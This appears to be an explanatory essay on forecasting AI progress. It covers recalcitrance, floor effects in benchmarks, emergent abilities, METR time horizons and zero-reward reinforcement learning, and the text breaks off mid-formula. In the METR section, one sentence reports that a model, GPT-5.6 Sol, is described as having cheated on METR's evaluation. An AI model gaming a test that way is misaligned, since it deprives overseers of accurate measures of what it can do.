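# Why weak AI systems can be hard to improve, and what early progress tells forecasters

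## What it means for a weak system to be hard to improve

Most AI systems start out worse than people at their intended task, and some later become better. How early progress compares with later progress matters for forecasting, because if weak systems are unusually hard to improve, a slow start can still be followed by fast progress. Early progress has been fast on some tasks and slow on others. Chess programs reached the level of a human beginner around 1957, almost as soon as anyone had written a complete one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). AI Impacts, a group that collects data on the history of AI, has limited trust in its sources for those early ratings. Image recognition took over 14 years to match an untrained person, according to the group's companion study, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*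 (2020).

"Hard to improve" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. The claim that vision programs were harder to improve than chess programs while both were weak could mean any of the three.

Saying that a weak system is hard to improve can mean that gains below human level take more effort than gains at higher levels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a strong version of this claim in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that building a machine with the general intelligence of a "village idiot" would almost certainly take longer than getting from there to a machine far cleverer than any human.

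Calling a weak system hard to improve can also mean that its gains are real, and perhaps even easy to make, but do not show, which is the visibility claim. A child who takes a university physics exam at six and again at ten will score zero both times, despite having learned a great deal in between. Gains can be hidden even when the test is well chosen. Bostrom imagines a program with two parts, one full of special tricks and one that reasons in a general way, which always gives the better of their two answers. Engineers improve the general part steadily, but as long as its answers are worse than those from the tricks, the program's output does not change, and an outsider sees spending without progress. Once the general part overtakes the tricks, the output improves at the pace the general part had been improving all along.

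The prediction claim is that progress below human level, whether large or small, is a poor guide to what comes next. It is more about what forecasters can infer than about the machines. It can be true even where early gains are obvious and take little effort, because a method may improve a system quickly up to a certain point and no further. If every gain takes a lot of effort but always about the same amount, forecasters can extrapolate from past progress, so the claim can be false even where improvement is hard.

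### Below whose level?

A system's capability on a task is what it can do under stated conditions, such as the instructions, tools and time it is given. A score measures that capability, and the visibility claim depends on the difference between capability and score.

Human level means performance equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated task. The human range on a task runs from a beginner to the best human. In chess, AI Impacts puts it at roughly 800 to 2882 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. A system is weak if it performs below the human range on the task, or below whichever human group the speaker has named.

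The definition needs both the task and the group. A pocket calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but cannot plan a day trip. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, argued in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that "overall intelligence" is hard to quantify because AI was already superhuman at chess and mental arithmetic but subhuman at much else.

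The choice of group matters just as much. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 edition of the ImageNet contest, in which a program may offer five labels for each photograph and gets credit if one of them is right. It failed on 15.3% of the images. AI Impacts had five people without training attempt the task, and they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. So AlexNet, at just under 85%, was above human level if the group is the median of those five. It was below the best of them. It was a long way below a trained annotator who had learned many of the categories and failed on only 5.1%. (The five were AI Impacts' own people and some friends, working without a time limit, so the 81% is a rough marker and no more.)

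Markers for lower levels of human skill are often missing. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to time how long machines took to get from the worst performance to average human skill and beyond, but for some tasks researchers had tested programs only against experts. Such a program is recorded as "below human level" whether it is hopeless or nearly expert, so nobody can say when it passed a beginner.

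Bostrom drew human level as one horizontal line on a graph of general intellectual ability, set at what a representative adult can do with modern reference works and tools. The line works as a sketch, but it is misleading if readers expect real systems to cross it at a single moment. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's category of "savant" AI, systems that far surpass people in some areas while remaining far below them in others, and her criticism of the assumption that AI moves in a line from narrow to human-level to superintelligent. *Superhuman isn't well specified* similarly objects to questions like "is it human level?", which reduce many dimensions to a yes or a no. Such questions have a clear answer for chess, as the essay allows, but not for most paid work.

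### Effort, resistance and the unit of gain

Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence and dI/dt is how fast it rises. In his terms, O is optimization power, the skilled effort put into improving the system, and R is recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. He wrote the formula for systems at or above human level, but it applies just as well to weaker ones.

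Rearranged, the equation gives R = O ÷ (dI/dt), so recalcitrance is effort per unit of gain. Suppose two teams each raise a program's score by 2 points in a year, one with 4 engineers and the other with 400. They progress equally fast, but recalcitrance is 2 engineer-years per point for the first and 200 for the second. Progress in a field may therefore be slow because the problem is hard or because the field has few people and little money, and the dates of milestones alone are not enough to tell which. AI Impacts dated the milestones in chess and vision but did not count the people, money and computing power behind them. So its figure of 14 years for image recognition reflects dI/dt but is not enough to determine R.

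Critics have complained that the formula's terms are not properly defined. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. *What is optimization power, formally?* adds that Bostrom's book comes closest to defining optimization power when it relates it to recalcitrance and the rate of change, which is circular. The complaint is fair if someone offers the formula as a law of nature. But to compare one stretch of progress with another, a forecaster can pick a task, measure the gain on a stated scale, and count the effort separately in engineer-years, dollars or computing operations. The formula then defines recalcitrance, but it can't be used to predict progress until somebody finds out how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

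Benthall shows how much hangs on that. Let the effort be αI + β, where β is the work of outside researchers and αI is what the system contributes to its own improvement (Bostrom calls the point where the system's share becomes the larger one the crossover). If recalcitrance is a constant k, then

dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in step with intelligence, as γI + δ, then

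dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

and the speed settles towards the fixed value α/γ. Growth becomes linear and there is no explosion. Benthall writes that Bostrom does not mention recalcitrance rising with intelligence. That is not right: Bostrom notes that people often make the easiest improvements first, and he compares the general situation to a jigsaw puzzle, easy at the corners and edges, hard in the middle and easy again near the end.

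For a weak system, the αI term is close to zero, so the speed is roughly β/(γI + δ), or outside effort divided by resistance. The claim that weak systems are harder to improve means that γ is negative in this range, so resistance falls as the system gets better. Progress towards human level then speeds up even if the researchers work no harder and the system contributes nothing to its own development, so acceleration alone is not a sign of self-improvement.

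All of this assumes that a unit of gain means the same thing at the bottom of the scale as at the top, but usually no fact settles whether it does. ImageNet is a good test case. The best program in the 2010 contest got 28.2% of the images wrong, worse than any of the five untrained people. AlexNet's 15.3% in 2012 beat their median, and in 2015 a network with an error rate of about 4.5% did slightly better than the trained annotator. So programs finished rising from below the human range between 2010 and 2012, and went from untrained to trained human level between 2012 and 2015. The yearly rates below are calculated from these error rates.

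| Unit of gain | 2010–2012, per year | 2012–2015, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | down 6.5 | down 3.6 |
| Error rate, in proportion | down 26% | down 33% |
| Images labelled per mistake | up 1.5 | up 5.2 |

After programs passed the untrained people, progress slowed by almost half when measured in percentage points, but it sped up a little when measured in proportion and more than tripled in speed when measured in images per mistake. No single unit is correct, because percentage points matter more to someone who fixes wrong labels by hand, while someone who wants to leave the program unattended cares about how long it runs between mistakes. At least in this case, then, whether progress was slower below human level depends on the unit. Some conclusions do hold across units. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* checked whether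 AlexNet was a leap worth more than ten years of earlier progress, using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found each time that it was not.

Elo ratings seem more solid, since a 100-point lead implies the same expected result, about 64% of the available points, between two novices as between two grandmasters. But this makes 100-point gaps equal only in expected results. It takes a further assumption to treat them as equal in skill, or in any sense that would let one compare the effort behind them.

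### How developers make language models

Most of the current argument is about language models, which developers build in stages. They start by training a neural network to predict text. At each position in a passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and training adjusts the network to raise the probability of what came next. The pretraining loss, or average error, is the mean of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next piece. The loss is 0.69 if p is always one half and 2.3 if p is always one tenth. This training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program or a second model grades them, and training makes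 attempts like the better-graded ones more likely. Finally, they put the model inside a scaffold, a program that prompts it, runs tools such as a web browser for it and combines its answers.

Each stage takes its own kind of effort and presumably has its own recalcitrance. More text and computing power may do little for a skill that reinforcement learning improves quickly, or the other way round. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, which governments commissioned after the 2023 Bletchley summit, finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A claim that a model is below human level should therefore specify the version, since the same base model can fall short of a human group without a scaffold and surpass it with one.

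The language models of late 2026 are above human level on many tests and below it on others. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford HAI's yearly survey, records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the contestants' time limit. But on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, the best model was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Models beat human experts on graduate-level science questions in 2025, scoring 93% against 81.2%, according to the survey's figures as cited by the trade magazine R&D World. The gaps can also close fast, so any such list is out of date within months. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, Stanford HAI reports that AI agents went from 12% to about 66%.

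## How test scores hide gains at the low end

When AI agents go from 12% to 66% on a test, their improvement is easy to see. A floor effect hid the progress of the child who scored zero in physics twice. A test has a floor effect when it is so hard for those taking it that they all score near zero, or near what guessing would earn, despite real differences between them.

A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with four options scores 25% on average, so that is the test's floor. If the model then learns the answers to 4% of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.25, or 28%. On a test of 100 questions, luck alone typically shifts a guesser's score by about 4 points, so this gain would be hard to distinguish from chance. The test would need roughly 800 questions for a 3-point difference to stand out.

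All-or-nothing marking can hide large gains. Suppose a model gives the right option on a multiple-choice question a probability of 5%. After more training, it gives that option 40%, but it gives one of the wrong options 45%. It picks a wrong option and scores zero both times, even though the right option is now only five percentage points behind the top one. Recording the probability of the right option would show the gain.

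The effect is strongest when a task has many steps and every step must succeed. If a system gets each step right with probability p, independently, and cannot repair an error, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps, a reliability of 0.5 per step gives a success rate of about 0.000001. A reliability of 0.7 gives 0.0008, 0.9 gives 0.12 and 0.99 gives 0.82. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the error rate per step by two fifths, but on a test of 100 such tasks, the improved system would still score zero about 92% of the time.

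None of this makes the early gains expensive. Suppose that a team of constant size halves the system's error rate per step every year:

| Year | Reliability per step | 20-step tasks completed | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 7% | 5 |
| 3 | 0.938 | 28% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.969 | 53% | 22 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 73% | 44 |
| 6 | 0.992 | 85% | 88 |

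Each halving of the error rate takes the same team one year, so recalcitrance is constant here if gains are measured in halvings. But the score on 20-step tasks rises by 0.3 points in the first year and by about 25 in the fourth. An outsider would think the problem had been very hard at first and then became much easier. Compounding can therefore explain a flat start even if early gains take no more effort than later ones. Early gains might also take more effort, but finding out requires measuring that effort.

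### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect between 2022 and 2024, mostly by comparing language models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a graph, scores for such an ability stay at chance over a range of model sizes and then climb well above it. The paper concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

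Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that sudden jumps in model performance come from the metric. For example, on a sum with a five-digit answer, successively larger models might get each digit right with probability 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Marking each digit separately would show steady improvement, but accepting only complete answers would give scores of 3%, 17% and 59%, which looks more like a takeoff.

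That explains some of the jumps, but others remained when the metric was changed. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even under continuous metrics. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. A network with too few layers lacks the ability, so its failing score is accurate. But the retrieval problem is artificial, and one such case does not show how many of the jumps on ordinary tests have the same cause.

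*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the literature, finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps in scores but leave others. One kind of jump that remains appears when researchers train the same network many times from different random starting values. The scores fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without it, even though the average across all the networks changes gradually. The survey also cites abrupt reorganisations inside networks. A small model that scores at chance may therefore have partial ability or none, and telling which requires a finer measurement.

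### Two recent rises from the floor

Scores have also risen quickly from the bottom of the scale as newer models arrived. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, is a set of interactive environments from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to explore, build a model of how the environment works, set its own goals from sparse rewards, and plan a path to them.

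People can solve all of the environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model at the test's release in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. A revision in April put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. A forecaster could have learned almost nothing from the gap between those two scores. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the scaffold that the tester puts around a model, and the Standard one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses.

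The foundation also ran GPT-6 Astra that day with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which has features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The model scored 99.9%. The extra 37 points came from the change of harness, but a chart running from 0.5% in spring to 99.9% in autumn would make them look like progress over time. The like-for-like rise was from about 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months.

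It is tempting to read that rise as steady improvement that the score had been hiding. This may be part of it, but the scores alone cannot settle the matter, because a sudden improvement in the models would have produced the same curve. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation took the second view of the last stretch: on OpenAI's page for the model he called it "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". (That is a comment on a product page, so it deserves some discount.)

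FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics test from the research group Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or two or three of its 50 problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The two percentages refer to different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version with 43 problems at this level, which Epoch published in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A mistake in a problem or its answer key can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Such mistakes may explain part of the low early score, but a rise from about 5% to nearly 98% is too large to attribute to the corrections without evidence that the early models had solved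 the faulty problems.

### How reliability per step turns into length

Solving pⁿ = 0.5 for n gives the number of steps that a system completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.9, a system has about a 50% chance of completing a task of 7 steps. At 0.99 the length rises to 69 steps, and at 0.999 to 693. On a test of single steps, going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the score by less than one percentage point, which looks like slowing progress, yet it multiplies the length of task the system can complete by ten. Tests therefore hide the gains of weak systems when the tasks are long and those of strong systems when the tasks are short.

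Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made this argument about strong models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, then measured how far real models depart from the formula. To test how long a model could carry out a plan when it needed neither planning nor outside knowledge, they put a dictionary in the prompt that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

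All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant error rate would have a 50% chance at turn 15 if it got about 95.5% of steps right, which is noticeably lower than the models' accuracy on the first step. Larger models lasted for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. However, Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because no family had more than four sizes.

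The models' accuracy fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier answers that the model could see so that it contained wrong answers at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record had no errors, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as more errors were inserted. Models with over 200 billion parameters were close to perfect at turn 100 when the record had no errors, but they also got worse as errors were added.

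Sinha and colleagues use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes after it has already made some. They propose that training to predict text teaches a model to continue whatever text it is given, and after a run of mistakes the most likely continuation is another mistake. By contrast, people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

"Thinking" models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to reason at length before they answer, did not have this problem. The thinking versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Written reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues raised the number of words per turn until a model's accuracy fell below 80%. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest models they tried, could handle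 no more than six words. Among the thinking models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176.

The experiment contradicts the assumption that errors are independent, at least for models that answer directly. It doesn't test the assumption that errors are fatal, because the measure gives no credit for a mistake that the model later corrects. Such corrections matter a lot in real work. A programmer who gets one step in ten wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes gets 99% of steps right in the end, and on the formula can go 69 steps instead of 7. A weak system might therefore become far more capable by learning to find its own mistakes, even if it makes them just as often. The task of adding up numbers from a dictionary also differs greatly from real work, and Sinha and colleagues describe success on it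 as necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of task length for practical tasks comes from METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justified the measure by observing that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps, which is close to the compounding argument.

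Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. The method does not always work: for 29% of the tasks in the current suite METR had no valid timings and used an expert's value, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, six times each, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

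log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, α is the agent's general ability, and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is α/β. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

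The standard remedy for a floor effect is to include tasks of varied difficulty, as METR's suite does. Its tasks take people from seconds to about 30 hours, so even a weak model completes some of them. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of 4 minutes. In 2025, o3 reached about 110 minutes and GPT-5 about 137 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024 on. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had covered. Most of the new values were within the earlier margins of error (METR, 2026).

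Nguyen and Fithian think this scale works differently for weak and strong models. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models, replacing METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes a few minutes. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

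METR's scale exaggerated gains in the range that the models of 2023 and 2024 passed through, which is the opposite of a floor effect. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential rise. They estimated the models' abilities directly, without converting to human time, and the rescaled estimates nearly matched METR's chart. But a forecaster who treats equal distances on that chart as equal gains will misjudge some of the early gains.

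### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

METR's data also offer a way to test the compounding formula outside a toy task. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that one simple assumption explained the first results well. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing for every minute that a person would need for the task. This is the 20-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, then

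chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

and h works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The model gives definite predictions for other levels of reliability. An agent with a horizon of two hours should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 39 minutes, 90% of the time at 18 minutes and 99% of the time at just under 2 minutes. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons had doubled at the same pace, since a halving of the failure rate doubles both. Ord was careful to call the evidence merely suggestive.

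Later analysts fitted curves that let the failure rate vary, and found that it appeared to fall as a task went on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that agents probably have no constant half-life and that their failure rates decline systematically. If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a task would be less likely to fail in the second.

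Zhao argues that the success curve cannot support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In an invented example, every task has a constant failure rate, but half have a half-life of 10 minutes and half 1,000 minutes. Average success is 75% on tasks of 10 minutes, 62% at 20 minutes, 52% at 40 minutes and 47% at 80 minutes. The curve drops and then levels off because agents fail nearly all the hard tasks longer than half an hour, while their success on the easy ones falls slowly. The same shape could be mistaken for agents becoming more reliable after the first half hour.

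Plenty of evidence suggests that METR's tasks differ in this way. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. More generally, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on task length and luck in each run.

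Zhao works out a better test that uses repeated runs. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of the same one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. This still holds when some tasks are harder than others, provided that runs are independent and the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. If both short runs succeed more often than the long run does, the failure rate must be rising over the course of a task, at least on average.

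In METR's earlier data they were more common for all five frontier models that Zhao examined, even when he compared only runs from different batches to avoid counting shared technical faults as agreement. Another analysis he cites supports the same conclusion. The task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding was, on average, 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant failure rate would make it 4 times shorter.

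So failure rates may rise during a task, as they did in the dictionary experiment. But Zhao's result is uncertain, because in METR's larger suite it depends on how METR obtained the human times, and because the same pattern would appear if human time only roughly indicated difficulty. He concludes that distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that test the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues ran such an experiment, on a far simpler task.

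For weak systems, variation in task difficulty matters more than the exact shape of the failure rate. The formula pⁿ gives a system with a per-step reliability of 0.5 the same chance of completing every 20-step task, about one in a million. If some tasks of that length are much easier than others, the system will complete a few of those, and its score will start rising earlier and rise more gradually than the formula predicts. Small random errors also poorly explain tasks that an agent fails every time, because an agent that made only such errors should sometimes succeed. The agent may lack a particular skill, in which case greater reliability elsewhere will not help.

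### Why METR's suite no longer measures the best models well

METR can place a model on its scale only if the model completes some tasks and fails others. The best models of 2026 fail very few of METR's tasks. This is a ceiling effect, the same problem as a floor effect but at the top of the scale. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

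According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR gave only a lower bound for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, "at least 16 hours", with a margin from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so a few lucky or unlucky runs can shift the estimate a lot. Since 8 May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June it could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which Metavert describes as having cheated.

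Longer tasks of the same sort would raise the ceiling, but critics also object that METR's tasks are too tidy. They have clear instructions and a program can mark them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR's original study also split its tasks by messiness, meaning how far they shared the awkward features of real work, and that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI has released about its own research work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time on this work grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. These figures come from one company's own records, but they measure that work more directly than a suite of self-contained exercises does. They suggest that AI systems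 can complete long, tidy tasks and still do badly on messy ones, as METR has warned.

METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The tasks in the new suite are more open-ended and take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement and fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

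In another of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, so the models were again at the floor. METR would count zero useful designs whether the models had no idea how to design an evaluation or their designs each had one disqualifying flaw. Researchers could tell these cases apart by grading the parts of each design separately, but that takes longer than a yes-or-no judgment.

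## Why training by trial and self-correction needs some initial ability

A floor effect on a test can hide a system's improvement from people reading the scores. In reinforcement learning, the score also drives the training, so a model that scores zero on every attempt may not improve at all. Low ability then makes the next gain take more effort, which is the effort claim about weak systems.

### From a group of attempts to an adjustment

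Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematics, is a common method for training language models on problems with a checkable answer. Verma (2026) explains it step by step in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong.

The model first attempts the same problem several times, say 16, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. A checking program gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt i in a group of G is then compared with the group's average:

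Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, in proportion to its size. (The original method also divides A by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the size of the adjustment but not its direction.)

If the model makes four attempts and two are right, the average score is 0.5, so each right attempt gets +0.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If one attempt out of 16 is right, it gets +0.94 and each of the others gets −0.06. But if all 16 are wrong, the average is zero, every attempt gets zero, and the model doesn't change. Many versions add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but that can only keep the model close to where it started.

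Training therefore depends on how often a group contains a success. If the model solves a problem with probability s, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁶. That is 97% when s is 0.2, 1.6% when it is 0.001 and 0.0016% when it is 0.000001. On average, the model needs 5 attempts per success at the first rate, 1,000 at the second and a million at the third. According to Verma, generating attempts takes up most of the time in a training run, so the computing cost per success rises roughly in line with the number of attempts.

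A system that gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time will complete the whole task in about one in a million attempts. If it halves its error rate per step, 5% of its groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. A second halving raises this to 68%, and a third to 99%. The earlier discussion of test scores used the same example and assumed that each halving took equal effort. But a team that had only this training method and these 20-step tasks would need vastly more effort for the first halving than for the later ones. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would fall as the system improved.

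The share of groups that produce no adjustment would rise again at very high success rates, because a group of 16 right answers produces none either. At a success rate of 99.9%, about 98% of groups contain only right answers. Developers can usually deal with this by moving on to harder problems. When the success rate is very low, they need easier problems that develop the missing skill, and these may be hard to find.

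### Four methods that stayed at zero

Researchers have proposed several methods for training on problems that a model rarely solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether such methods work when the model never solves the problem.

The task was to find a path through a star-shaped network. Ten branches lead out from a central point, and each makes a path of ten points. The model receives a list of the links and the names of the centre and the point at the end of one branch, and has to write out the path between them. The task requires no outside knowledge, and a program can generate it at any difficulty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, never found a correct path. Picking a branch at random and copying it out correctly would give the right answer one time in ten, so the model presumably had trouble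 even following a branch to its end.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four methods:

- Dr. GRPO is a variant of the group method described above, here with five attempts per group.
- VinePPO gives credit to individual steps. It restarts the model several times from before and after a step and checks whether the step made success more common.
- Rewarding Progress does much the same, but a different model, the prover, completes the answers.
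- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, in the hope that it will try more varied answers.

All four methods stayed at a success rate of zero, although the two that score individual steps trained for about five times as long as the others. On a small version of the task, with three branches and paths of three points, the model started at a success rate of about 20%, and all four methods learned to solve it. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

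VinePPO failed because it calculates the credit for each step from complete successes. If none of the restarts succeeds, the success rate is zero both before and after the step, so the step gets no credit. With Rewarding Progress, the model learned nothing and often lapsed into repeating characters, even though Prakash and Buvanesh supplied provers that could already solve about 65% and 85% of the hard networks, and roughly half of the steps received some credit. They suspect that the provers worked too differently from the model for the credit to be useful. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning gives failed attempts very large negative weights when failure is nearly certain, which also drove the model into repetition. The method even failed on a medium-sized network that Dr. GRPO could solve.

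The experiment tested one small model on one artificial task. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods because no official code was available, and other versions might do better. But when every attempt in a group fails, the arithmetic is the same for a model of any size, so a larger model would only move the problem to harder tasks.

### What a run of zeros can mean

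Verma reports a training run that stalled in this way. The reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model never solved the task. Verma points out that such a run looks the same as one that is just slow to start.

The wait for a first success depends on the success rate, which can be estimated only roughly from a run of failures. Suppose each training step uses 64 problems with 16 attempts at each. At a success rate of 0.001, about one problem per step will have a successful attempt, and training can get going. At a rate of one in a million, that happens about once every 1,000 steps. In either case, an observer could see only failures in the first few steps.

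A model that is able to learn a task can also score zero because of how its training is set up. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Every attempt failed because the length limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) cut it off before the answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward rose to 2.96 out of roughly 3.

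In another of Verma's runs, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on hard competition mathematics, and 70% of the steps had zero reward. Verma had decided to stop the run before realising that the model was learning steadily from the other steps. These are one practitioner's records, mostly from small machines, but they are a reason not to read too much into a flat reward curve. A forecaster who saw only the reward could have concluded that the model in any of these three runs had reached its limit, and would have been wrong about two of them.

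### When the model marks its own answers

Many tasks have no program to check the answers. For these tasks, developers can have the model judge its own attempts, then train it on the ones it approves. This works only if the approved attempts are better than the rest.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the size of that improvement the generation–verification gap. It is the average score of the answers after selection by the model's own judgement, minus the average score before. If a model gets 20% of its answers right, and 36% of the answers it approves are right, the gap is 16 percentage points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement. Here that was 80 points, so the relative gap is 20%. (Song and colleagues calculate the ratio for each question and then average.)

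Low ability reduces the benefit in two ways. Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the model approves, and f the share of wrong answers that it approves. Then

accuracy of approved answers = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f)

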